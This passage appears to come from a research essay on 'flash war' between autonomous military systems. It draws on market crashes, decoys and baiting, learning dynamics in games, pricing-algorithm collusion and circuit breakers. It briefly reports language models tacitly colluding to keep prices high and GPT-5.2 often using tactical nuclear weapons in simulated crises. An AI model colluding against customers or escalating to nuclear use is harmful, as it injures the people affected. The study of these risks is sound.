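Decoys can also exhaust a defence. In the war in Ukraine, Russia has sent cheap decoy drones alongside armed ones to use up Ukrainian ammunition, and Ukraine has set out dummy weapons to attract Russian missiles. Suppose a defender has 100 interceptors and fires two at each target, which always destroys it. The defender can stop an attack by 40 armed drones with 20 interceptors left. If 60 identical-looking decoys accompany them, the defender can engage only half of the 100 targets, and about 20 armed drones get through.

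A more dangerous form of baiting makes a system strike the wrong target. In 2003, radar interference produced a false missile track that led a Patriot battery to shoot down a US Navy jet. An enemy that could create such a track deliberately might make a defence system fire on its own side's aircraft or on an airliner.

The same danger is a major objection to automatic retaliation in cyberspace. Suppose Country C wants Countries A and B to fight. It breaks into computers in A and uses them to attack B. B's software traces the attack to A rather than C and strikes back. A's software, which has recorded no attack on B, classifies the strike as unprovoked.

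Testing the tracing software on past attacks would not show whether it is safe. It might identify the attacker correctly in 99% of those cases, but those attackers had no automatic retaliation to exploit. Once others know that a government uses the software to trigger retaliation, they have a new reason to forge the evidence it relies on.

Finally, a government may want to provoke an overreaction that it can publicise. It could send an unarmed boat with a civilian crew close to a rival's armed drones in disputed waters. If the drones fired, it could present itself as the victim, or use the deaths to justify an attack it had already planned. Better sensors might not help, because the boat really would be there and approaching. The defender would have to recognise the political purpose, which a person on watch is more likely to do than a program that classifies radar contacts.

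### How baiting differs from spoofing

| | Spoofing | Baiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the false signal | Almost nothing, unless someone accepts the order | From very little for a false network signal to the price of a drone or the lives of a crew |
| Penalty if caught | Fines, a trading ban, possibly prison | Retaliation, loss of allies' trust, or an opponent who fixes the weakness |
| Legality | A crime in the United States | Mostly lawful in war, with important exceptions |
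| Who gains | The spoofer and, slightly, traders who ignore the order book | The side that sets the bait, or a third party, unless the reaction gets out of hand |

The laws of war generally permit ruses. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists decoys, camouflage and misinformation as lawful examples. It prohibits perfidy, such as pretending to be a civilian to kill or capture an enemy. A drone that imitates a missile is normally a lawful decoy, but a bomber may not imitate an airliner to carry out an attack. The permission applies only in armed conflict, so it would not excuse a government that tricked two countries at peace into fighting.

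Because baiting is legal, armies can openly buy decoys, train with them and write them into doctrine. A trading firm that made similar plans for spoofing would create evidence that could be used against it. Military designers should therefore expect deception as a matter of course.

Baiting is harder to repeat than spoofing. Sarao could use the same program thousands of times because the E-mini market is anonymous. A state that triggers a rival's defences shows the rival what set them off, so it may prefer to save the method for a war, when one use could be decisive.

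### When a state would want to trigger an opponent's system

Baiting is most attractive when the defender's reaction does the attacker little harm. In 1982 Israel was already fighting in Lebanon and risked only drones when it drew Syria's fire. In peacetime, the same trick could start a war. If revealing a radar is worth 10 units to the attacker, but carries a 2% chance of starting a war that would do it 1,000 units of harm, the attacker loses 10 units on average.

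The danger of baiting also depends on how the system reacts. The most common kind, baiting a defence that only shoots down incoming drones, wastes its missiles but does not start a chain of replies. Baiting a system that retaliates is much more dangerous and is the kind most likely to cause a flash war. A state has little reason to try it if the retaliation will fall on itself, but that does not deter a third party that expects the retaliation to fall on someone else.

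Fear of baiting gives designers a reason to build in restraint, but how strong a reason depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an apparent attack is real, *C* the cost of reacting to a false one, and *L* the cost of failing to react to a real one. If reacting always prevents the loss, it is the better choice whenever

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If an interceptor costs $2 million and the ship it protects is worth $1 billion, the ship should fire at anything with more than a 0.2% chance of being a real missile. Even designers who know about decoys may want the ship to fire at most of them, at least until ammunition runs low. But if a mistaken reaction could start a war costing $1 trillion, and failing to react to a real attack would cost $1 billion, the software should react only when the chance that the attack is real exceeds 99.9%. Since an attacker can forge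 much of the evidence, software would seldom have good grounds for that much confidence.

The calculation supports requiring human approval for retaliation much more strongly than for interception. It does not guarantee restraint, because a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate would set *L* far higher. If it thought holding back could also cost $1 trillion, the threshold would fall to 50%.

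Designers could instead keep the triggers secret, much as the simulated exchange hid its best prices. An enemy would then have to probe for them, at some risk. But secrecy also keeps a peaceful neighbour from learning what to avoid, so hiding the triggers to prevent baiting could make accidental triggering more likely.

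## Whether hostile intent makes interacting machines more or less stable

The firms trading on 6 May 2010 were competing with each other, but few had anything to gain from a crash. Opposing armed forces may want to destroy each other. This hostility could make their interacting machines less stable than trading programs, though there is also a serious argument that it would make them more stable.

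### Why hostility might make things worse

Enemies look for weaknesses in each other's systems and exploit them, for example by baiting. But exploiting a rival doesn't necessarily destabilise it, and an exploiter may prefer a victim that behaves predictably. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) models players who learn by trying small random variations on what they already do. A deceiver with information about a rival's variations can use it to distort what the rival learns. The paper proves that play then settles close to a new steady state, in which the rival is permanently misled.

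Enemies also hide their rules. Trading firms do too, but they can all see the same prices and orders. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, between players who see only their own results. They can still learn to play well, but slowly. Making their remaining errors ten times smaller takes at least 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with about 100 times as many if they could see each other's moves. Secrecy therefore doesn't rule out a stable outcome, but hostile forces are unlikely to get thousands of practice rounds.

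Altmann and Sauer argue that opposing militaries could never rehearse encounters between their swarms. Trading firms can't rehearse against their competitors' real programs either, but they learn from millions of trades that do little harm. Rival navies and air forces get a little experience of this kind when they shadow each other in peacetime, but it could mislead them, because either side might switch to different rules in a crisis.

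Finally, a trader who pauses usually gives up a little profit, while a force that pauses may lose its weapons, though investors who have borrowed heavily may have to sell at the worst moment and some forces can wait safely. Horowitz and colleagues quote Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, who held that a balance is stable only if neither side could, by attacking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. The danger of pausing therefore depends on how vulnerable the forces are, which governments can change.

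### Why hostility might help

The mutual fund's selling algorithm treated heavy trading as a sign of willing buyers. A military designer is less likely to trust a signal that an opponent could influence, and will usually plan for deception and attack.

Planning for an attack can mean firing sooner. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling pointed out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, making one error rarer generally makes the other more common. Patriot's designers set such broad criteria for identifying missiles, to avoid missing one, that a returning British jet met them.

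The two sides also usually share an interest in avoiding an unwanted war. Schelling called such situations mixed-motive, because the parties are partly opponents and partly partners. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that a country's own military policy can include working with potential enemies to prevent surprise attack. No trader in 2010 had a comparable reason to protect the market as a whole.

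However, a shared interest in peace may not be enough to prevent war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players who both want peace could still go to war, because each might attack out of fear that the other, equally afraid, would attack first.

The historical record is fairly reassuring, but it reflects decisions by people who had time to think. Horowitz and colleagues write that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation, and that nuclear-armed states have spent heavily on preventing it. They cite the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argued that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. Altmann and Sauer describe Cold War false alarms caused by sunlight on clouds and by training tapes accidentally fed into a warning system. People could check these alarms because ballistic missiles would have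 taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers several hours. We can't assume that escalation will be as rare when machines respond to each other in seconds.

The last argument for stability is that a military confrontation involves a few governments with strong reasons for caution, while thousands of traders paid little attention to one another's safety. But traders were cautious about their own safety, and their automatic pauses were part of the reason buyers disappeared. A government's caution can also endanger others, for instance when it puts its forces on high alert. Still, research on how opponents learn suggests that the number of participants matters.

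### What happens when opponents learn

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a penny if the choices are the same, and the opponent wins a penny if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, is for both to choose at random with equal odds.

Suppose both players use multiplicative weights, a common learning rule that makes an option more likely the better it would have done. Let *x* be the matcher's chance of playing heads and *y* the opponent's. With a moderately large step size, each round multiplies

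- the matcher's odds of heads, *x*/(1 − *x*), by *e*<sup>2*y* − 1</sup>
- the opponent's odds of heads, *y*/(1 − *y*), by *e*<sup>1 − 2*x*</sup>

If the matcher starts at 60% heads and the opponent at 50%, the opponent begins to favour tails. The matcher follows, so the opponent swings back towards heads, and the matcher follows again. Each reacts to where the other was a moment ago, and the swings grow:

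| Round | Matcher's chance of heads at each turning point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 23 | 4% |
| 34 | 99% |

Up to the last turning point, the matcher's chance of heads averages 50% and the opponent's 57%. Over a longer run, both averages approach 50%. The players' actual play moves further from the equilibrium, but someone who looked only at the averages would think they were learning it.

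Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this movement away from equilibrium is general in zero-sum games where the equilibrium mixes all the options. They argue that it also occurs with related learning rules and with step sizes that shrink over time. Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, showed that play can start extremely close to equilibrium and still leave both players stuck near a single choice for long periods.

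Learning can also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until the outcome can't be predicted. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated rock-paper-scissors between two players who never forget past results. When ties were worth nothing, the players' strategies moved in regular patterns. The researchers then made each tie a gain for one player and an equal loss for the other, which kept the game zero-sum. Learning was chaotic from three of the five starting points they listed when ties were worth a quarter of a win, and from four when ties were worth half a win.

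Gradually forgetting past results can prevent this. If each new round of matching pennies reduced the weight of all earlier rounds by 20%, the swings in the example would shrink by about 6% a round, and both players would settle at 50%.

Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, varied both the players' memory and the degree of conflict between them in two-player games with random payoffs and 50 possible moves for each player. When memories were long and payoffs partly opposed, strategies often never settled, and the players' results alternated between calm periods and bursts of large changes, as market prices do. Behaviour was most complicated when payoffs were moderately opposed.

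More conflict can also make play more stable. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that the range of conditions that produces chaos shrinks as a two-player game approaches zero-sum. In the limiting case they analysed, with very many moves and gradual learning, two completely opposed players settle into stable strategies if they forget past results at all. The players in Sato and colleagues' model were also completely opposed but forgot nothing.

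*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) seems to contradict this. The paper looked for cycles in which players' best replies to each other eventually lead back to where they started. These cycles became more common as payoffs became more opposed. With ten moves per player and strongly opposed payoffs (a correlation of −0.7), 97.3% of games had at least one. The difference probably comes from how the players respond. A player who always plays the best reply can never settle on a mixture, such as playing heads 50% of the time, whereas players who learn gradually and forget past experience can.

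All these games have random payoffs, and real contests may differ from typical random games. Pangallo and colleagues compare this to a problem in ecology, where models of random ecosystems suggested that large ones should be unstable, yet many real ones have lasted a long time.

Adding players makes a game less likely to settle into a stable pattern. Sanders and colleagues found that with three or more players, even a zero-sum game can be chaotic when the players forget past results slightly, and that the range of conditions producing chaos grows with each extra player. This supports the argument that a confrontation between two governments should be more stable than a crowded market. But each independent learner counts as a player, so two swarms of 50 drones would be 100 players if every drone learned separately.

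### Unstable strategies and escalating violence

In matching pennies, neither player can lose more than a penny a round, however much their strategies swing. A military version might have a raider choose between two channels and a patrol choose which one to guard. Unstable learning would make both switch back and forth between channels, but it would not make either use more force.

Sato and colleagues note that even in chaotic play, each player's average result is the same as at equilibrium. Results vary more from round to round, which matters if one bad round could sink a ship, but the losses don't build up. Escalation requires more violent moves that can leave both sides worse off, and these games don't include them. A game with such moves is not zero-sum, so proofs about zero-sum games provide little evidence about whether a flash war would happen.

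Instability may be more harmful when agents share interests. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes chaotic learning among agents whose interests strongly align. They persistently fail to coordinate, and even their average results are worse than at equilibrium. Two patrols that both want to avoid a collision face this kind of coordination problem.

Changing a learning rule to make it stable in one kind of game can make it unstable in another. Cheung and Piliouras studied an "optimistic" version of the multiplicative weights learning rule, which gives extra weight to the latest round. It settles in zero-sum games but is chaotic in coordination games, where both players gain from the same outcomes. The ordinary version does roughly the opposite. A navy that chose a learning rule for its stability in simulated combat might therefore find it erratic when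 the task was to keep out of a rival's way.

Nor does a stable outcome have to be peaceful. Two forces could settle permanently into shooting at each other whenever they meet.

### Two patrol swarms

In a hypothetical example, two swarms regularly meet in a disputed strait. Both governments want to avoid a fight, but each swarm malfunctions and opens fire in one encounter out of 10,000. Each swarm's sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false warning in 1% of peaceful encounters.

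Suppose a fight costs a side 100 units if the other swarm shoots first, but only 30 if its own does. Firing makes sense once the chance of an attack exceeds 30%, because waiting then costs more on average. How worrying a warning is depends on what the other swarm is likely to do:

| The other swarm's behaviour | Chance that it attacks in an encounter | Chance of an attack after a warning |
|---|---|---|
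| Fires first only if it malfunctions | 0.01% | 1% |
| Also fires whenever its own sensor gives a warning | About 1% | 50% |
| Belongs to a side that is ready to start a fight | 20% (assumed) | 96% |

If each side expects the other to ignore warnings, both should ignore them, and about one encounter in 5,000 ends in a fight. The figure rises to about one in 50 if each expects the other to fire on a warning, because both should then fire too, although neither government has become more hostile. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear, and it arises here without any error in the programs' calculations. A false rumour that one side had changed its software could be enough to move both from ignoring warnings to firing on them.

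The danger depends on the advantage of shooting first. If shooting first reduced a side's losses only from 100 to 80, firing would make sense only when the chance of attack was above 80%. A warning that meant a 50% chance of attack would no longer justify firing, so both sides would do better to wait even if they distrusted each other's software. Governments could reduce the advantage of shooting first by keeping the swarms further apart or by using drones cheap enough to lose.

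Now suppose one side is hostile and attacks in a fifth of encounters. A warning then means a 96% chance of attack, so the other swarm should fire at once even if shooting first helps only a little. Reassurance won't solve this, because the suspicion is correct. The aggressor could also bait the other swarm into shooting first.

Most of these fights would begin with a human decision, and few with a false alarm. Out of 100 encounters, 20 would end in a planned attack and fewer than one in a shot fired because of a false warning. The machines could still affect who shot first and how far the fighting spread. Better sensors or software that reacts less readily would do little to prevent planned attacks. Forces that could survive an attack and hit back might do more, by giving the aggressor less reason to plan one.

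## Learning algorithms that collude, and adaptive military agents

Learning made opponents erratic in matching pennies, but it does not always have that effect. In simulated markets, competing programs have repeatedly learned to keep prices high without being told to cooperate and with no way to communicate. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors hold back without any agreement because each expects the others to retaliate. This harms customers, but the same kind of restraint between armed forces could prevent a war.

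### How pricing programs learned to keep prices high

The best-known experiment comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from taking that action in that situation. After every move, the program updates the cell it has just used:

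new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × best estimate in the new situation).

Here *α* sets how much a new result counts, and *δ* sets how much later profits count. Suppose *α* = 0.15, *δ* = 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. If the program earns 0.3 and the best estimate in its new situation is 5.2, the value in the cell rises to about 5.04. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks at random so that it also tests other actions. Calvano and colleagues made these random choices rarer over time.

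Two such programs set prices for competing firms whose products each cost 1 to make. At prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sold

*q*₁ = *e*<sup>4(2−*p*₁)</sup> / (*e*<sup>4(2−*p*₁)</sup> + *e*<sup>4(2−*p*₂)</sup> + 1).

A firm that undercut its rival therefore gained customers, but not all of them. Two firms that cared only about the current round would both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93 and earn 51% more. The programs could choose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and they stored only the last price each had charged. There were therefore 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices to choose from in each, 3,375 cells.

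The programs played until neither had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, this took an average of 850,000 periods. That is about 19 months if the programs set a price every minute, or over 2,300 years if they set one every day.

Depending on the settings, the programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competition. In the main experiment of 1,000 sessions, the share was 85%, which meant about 44% more profit than under competition. The share fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When the programs had no memory or gave no weight to future profits, they priced almost competitively, as one would expect if high prices depended on the threat of retaliation.

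Calvano and colleagues looked for that threat by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period and then letting both carry on. The other program cut its price too. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time, and on average it reduced the first program's future profits by 3% to 4%.

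No pair learned to punish a price cut forever. Both programs kept making random choices during training, so a pair with such a rule would soon have triggered it by accident and become stuck at low prices.

### Petrol stations, traders and language models

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations do not reveal what software they use, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures of its pricing changed within four weeks, for instance if it began to change prices more often and to react faster to competitors.

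Margins rose only at adopting stations that had local competition. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, put the average increase from adoption at about 15%, and the increase in small markets where every station adopted at almost 40%. An MSI (2024) notice for a later talk by Ershov gives 30% for those markets, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

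In markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to immediately match a competitor's price cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. This fits a rule that punishes undercutting. But the economists could not see the software, so they could not tell whether it had learned such a rule or competing stations had bought the same product.

Simulated traders can collude too. In Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, traders with private information learned to earn more than competition would allow. When random trading caused little noise and most other investors were insensitive to information, they learned to hold back unless the price suggested that another trader had stopped holding back. Under other conditions, the high profits came from what the paper calls over-pruning, in which a trader gives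 up on an aggressive strategy after some unlucky results and never tries it enough to learn that it is profitable. The profits look much the same in both cases, although traders do not deter each other when over-pruning is the cause.

Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in a market like Calvano and colleagues' and told it to maximise long-run profit. Two copies reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 periods. Their written plans sometimes included the aim of avoiding price wars. When the researchers replaced a copy's plans with a sentence stating that aim, its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. The main result also held for the much more capable GPT-5.2.

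How a firm uses a model can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Language models kept prices high when they read the full price history and set a price each period. Other models received summaries instead, and only occasionally updated a range of prices and the probability of charging each one. When these models played each other, their prices moved towards competitive levels.

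Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the competitors themselves.

| Competitors | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
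| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Most differences between competitors weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Opposing armed forces are likely to differ in several of these ways at once.

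### Whether the programs had really learned to punish

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) object that Q-learning finds collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a real firm. The competitors must also all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though another pricing rule would earn more. They argue that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange all this.

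The training partner matters too. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs with learning switched off. The programs priced 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price when paired with their training partners, but only 13% of the way when paired with new ones.

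Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also reproduced the price war after a forced price cut. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which should have benefited its rival. In 94% of pairs, the rival cut its own price, much as it did after an undercut, and prices then recovered in the same way.

They explain this without any punishment. In 89% of pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same high prices, or to the same cycle of prices, so the programs would have returned there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same thing in 92% of their sessions, but they saw it as a readiness to resume cooperation. They also argued that the return was not purely mechanical, because after a small forced price cut, both programs went even lower before they recovered, which makes more sense as a punishment. The later result for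 price increases weakens this argument, since there is no obvious reason why a rule meant to deter undercutting would respond to a price increase with a price war.

A test of whether deviation pays is more damaging. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which agrees with the original finding. But a program that planned the best possible series of prices against its partner's fixed rules could have earned 17.5% more on average. In five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the gain was 10.4%. Prices stayed high because the programs' random experiments had faded out and neither program tried the right deviation.

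The programs also did badly against a rival that really did punish undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built one that charged a high price until somebody undercut it and then priced competitively forever. Within four periods, 77% of the trained programs had undercut it.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learning program that learned, by playing against other algorithms, to punish a deviation for exactly one period and then cooperate again. But a price chart that shows a fall and a recovery does not prove that a program has learned such a rule.

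Whether pricing programs collude often depends on how much they explore. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms with limited experimentation can lock in high prices, and gives a minimum probability that high prices will emerge. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. Other learning rules often lead to competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues tested seven in every pairing. Prices ended up competitive in 20 of the 21 markets that excluded one rule, which favours options it has rarely tried. Two copies of that rule kept prices near the maximum.

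### Trench truces and adaptive weapons

Armed opponents have learned restraint without a formal agreement. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod analysed the informal truces of the First World War, drawing on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's research. Along quiet parts of the Western Front, soldiers avoided firing at mealtimes or shelled the same empty spot at the same hour each day. Snipers sometimes shot at a wall to show how accurately they could fire if the other side broke the truce.

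Axelrod attributed this restraint to the same small units facing each other for weeks. Each could hurt the other, and each knew they would face each other again the next day. The soldiers did not need to trust or like each other. This is good evidence that hostile forces can learn to hold back, which supports the idea that adaptive weapons might do the same.

The truces also survived changes of personnel, because departing troops explained the local arrangement to their replacements. The Q-learning programs could not pass on an arrangement this way, because each had a table of numbers that worked with one partner and was nearly useless with another. Commanders eventually broke up many truces by ordering raids, which soldiers could not easily fake. A government could likewise break up a truce between adaptive weapons by changing its own weapons' instructions, so that the other side's weapons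 in effect faced a new opponent.

Getting enough practice is an even bigger problem. If two patrols met twice a week, 850,000 encounters would take over 8,000 years. Relearning with a new partner is quicker, but even 20,000 encounters would take about 190 years. A military would therefore have to train its agents in simulation, against its own guess at how the enemy behaves. The agents' first real encounter would then resemble the test with strangers, in which most of the cooperation disappeared.

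Calvano and colleagues' programs could not see their rivals' profits, just as opposing forces cannot see what the other side gains or loses from an outcome. But the programs did see every price exactly and without delay. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, giving one side less data on its rival's prices removed two-thirds of the price increase, and Dou and colleagues' traders learned to respond to each other only when there was little noise. A patrol that can't tell an attack from a malfunction or a sensor error is in a much worse position than any of these programs.

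Language models don't need long training for a new situation because they bring general knowledge to it. But their behavior in a market is a poor guide to how they act in a crisis. GPT-5.2 kept prices high in Fish and colleagues' test, yet it often used tactical nuclear weapons in Payne's simulated crises.

### A price war and an exchange of fire

In Calvano and colleagues' market, a deviation cost a few per cent of future profits and was over within about seven periods. The programs had plenty of chances to learn how to recover. Random choices became rarer as the main experiment went on, but each program still made about 250,000 of them, and many would have disrupted a period of high prices. Each disruption cost only a little simulated profit, whereas no government would let armed drones start thousands of real firefights to learn how to end one.

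Suppose two patrols each answer one shot with one shot, and one of them fires by mistake. The other replies, the first replies to that, and the exchange continues until somebody intervenes or runs out of ammunition. Neither side ever does more than return what it received. If each side instead lets a shot pass with probability *f*, the average number of replies is

(1 − *f*) / *f*.

That is one reply if *f* is 50%, four if it is 20% and 19 if it is 5%. Ending the exchange early therefore requires frequent forgiveness, which is riskier for a patrol than for a pricing program that loses a few sales by not responding to a price cut. If a patrol doesn't respond to a shot, it may lose a boat, and it cannot know whether the shot was a mistake or the start of an attack.

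The soldiers in the trenches faced the same problem and often fired two or three shots for every one they received. In the earlier model of reply and counter-reply, two sides that both did this would escalate very quickly. Axelrod noted that the exchanges usually died down anyway, because the side that had started one tended to accept the harsher reply without firing back. That depended on soldiers recognising the fire as a reply to their own, which a weapon that responds only to incoming fire would not do.

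### Restraint, retaliation or neither

The pricing experiments give little reason to hope that adaptive weapons will learn restraint by themselves. The conditions that helped the programs collude, such as very long practice with one partner and perfect information about its moves, are mostly missing between armed forces. Where restraint did appear, it may have lasted only because neither program had tried a strategy that could exploit it, and an enemy planning a war would look for such a strategy.

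These experiments also give little reason to fear that weapons will learn to retaliate without limit. Calvano and colleagues' programs could not charge less than about 1.43, so even the harshest punishment was mild, and the programs had no way to learn runaway escalation. To study that danger, researchers would need a game in which each side could respond with more force than it had received and losses carried over to the next round.

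The pricing programs do offer a warning about testing weapons. An adaptive weapon that behaves peacefully towards copies of itself, or towards the partner it trained with, may behave quite differently towards an unfamiliar opponent. Testers should try unfamiliar opponents and also sudden acts of restraint, such as a withdrawal. The pricing programs started a price war when a rival did something generous, and a weapon that had never seen an opponent back off might respond just as badly.

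## Circuit breakers in markets and halts between opposing forces

If adaptive weapons are unlikely to learn restraint, they need an external limit. Markets use circuit breakers, which automatically halt or limit trading when prices move too far too fast. Several writers on flash war have proposed a military version, but market halts work less reliably than these writers suggest and depend on conditions that are hard to reproduce between enemies.

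### Three kinds of halt

| Kind | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Logic, in E-mini futures (2010 settings) | A chain of automatic orders that would move the price more than 6 index points, about 0.5% | Trading pauses for five seconds |
| Price bands, in single US shares | The price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds | Trading pauses for at least five minutes |
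| Market-wide halt, in all US shares | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Trading stops for 15 minutes at 7% and again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% |

Stop Logic guards against a cascade of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to another investor's chosen level and set off the next sale.

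Craig Donohue, then chief executive of CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, described such a cascade from 6 May 2010 in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010). At 2:45:27 p.m. New York time, the E-mini was trading just under 1,070 points. Several sellers pushed it down to 1,062, which triggered a stop order for 150 contracts. That sale lowered the price to 1,060.25 and triggered more stop orders, which lowered it to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts then took it to 1,056. The fall from 1,062 to 1,056 took about five milliseconds and involved only about 400 contracts, and the next stop orders were about to be triggered.

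At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped matching orders for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, as long as they named a price. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price reached 1,097.

The pause interrupted the cascade, but whether it caused the recovery is less clear. Donohue gave it much of the credit and had an obvious interest in doing so. SPY, the fund that tracks the same index, began to rise at about the same time, although nobody had paused trading in it. Arbitrage between the two could explain that, but so could buyers who were about to return anyway. Stop Logic had also paused the E-mini several times in the autumn of 2008, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), so a market's troubles can continue after a pause.

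### The market-wide halt that did not happen

During the 2010 crash, one exchange's own safeguard paused trading in a single futures contract. There was no market-wide halt, because at that time of day the Dow would have had to fall 20% to trigger one, and it fell just under 10%. Many people nevertheless believe that the authorities stopped the crash by halting the market. Altmann and Sauer, for instance, write that circuit breakers set up by monitoring authorities suspended high-speed trading and prevented further avalanche effects.

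Trading in shares continued. The New York Stock Exchange had a slow mode for individual shares, meant to give buyers time to arrive, but sellers could send their orders to other exchanges. Procter & Gamble shares entered slow mode at 2:45:52 and hit their low 83 seconds later. Accenture shares entered it at 2:46:10 and fell to their low of one cent at 2:47:54.

Donohue argued that the slowdowns had diverted orders to places with fewer buyers. But 3M, the third example in his statement, reached its low almost five minutes before its slowdown began. The CFTC and SEC reported that others thought the slowdowns had helped by gathering buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

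Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”*, simulated shares traded on two exchanges that slowed down at different times. When the slowdowns were two minutes apart, prices collapsed twice. When they were one minute apart, the two shocks merged into a longer period of instability. But the simulation included traders programmed to sell heavily as soon as the larger exchange slowed, and this assumption caused part of the harm. The simulation also did not test two exchanges slowing down together, which would have been the most useful comparison.

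After the crash, US regulators introduced pauses that applied to a share on every exchange at once. At first, trading in an S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options*, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, stressed that all markets would "pause simultaneously". Price bands later replaced the 10% rule.

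### How well market halts work

Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated 1,000 traders dealing in a share worth 10,000 points. For 30,000 steps, about 15% of orders became mistaken sales at whatever price was available. They compared a trading halt with a price limit, under which the exchange raises any sell order below the lowest permitted price to that price. Both rules allowed the price to fall by a set amount over a set period.

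| Permitted fall | Average fall with a price limit | Average fall with a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points per 10,000 steps | 315 | 315 |
| 20 points per 2,000 steps | 302 | 207 |
| 20 points per 1,000 steps | 577 | 297 |
| 1,000 points per 10,000 steps | 2,054 | 2,054 |

The last rule was useless because it allowed the price to fall at therate it was already falling, about 520 points per 10,000 steps. A rule can stop a crash only if it allows a slower fall than the crash itself. The third rule lets the price fall by about 600 points in 30,000 steps, which is close to what happened under the price limit. The halt did better over short periods because the price limit left unfilled sell orders at each old limit, and buyers had to fill them before the price could rise.

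The halt worked in this model partly because the mistaken orders ended at a fixed time, whether or not anyone was trading, so waiting always helped. The simulated traders also never hurried to sell before a halt, though Mizuta and Yagi acknowledge that real traders may.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) explain why circuit breakers might speed up a fall in prices. Investors cannot sell during a halt, whatever news arrives. As the price nears the threshold that triggers one, some sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility and trading volume rose near the threshold in E-mini data from 2013 to 2020. Investors would be nervous after a fall of nearly 7% even if no halt were possible, so the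 data fit the theory but do not show how much of the selling the threshold caused.

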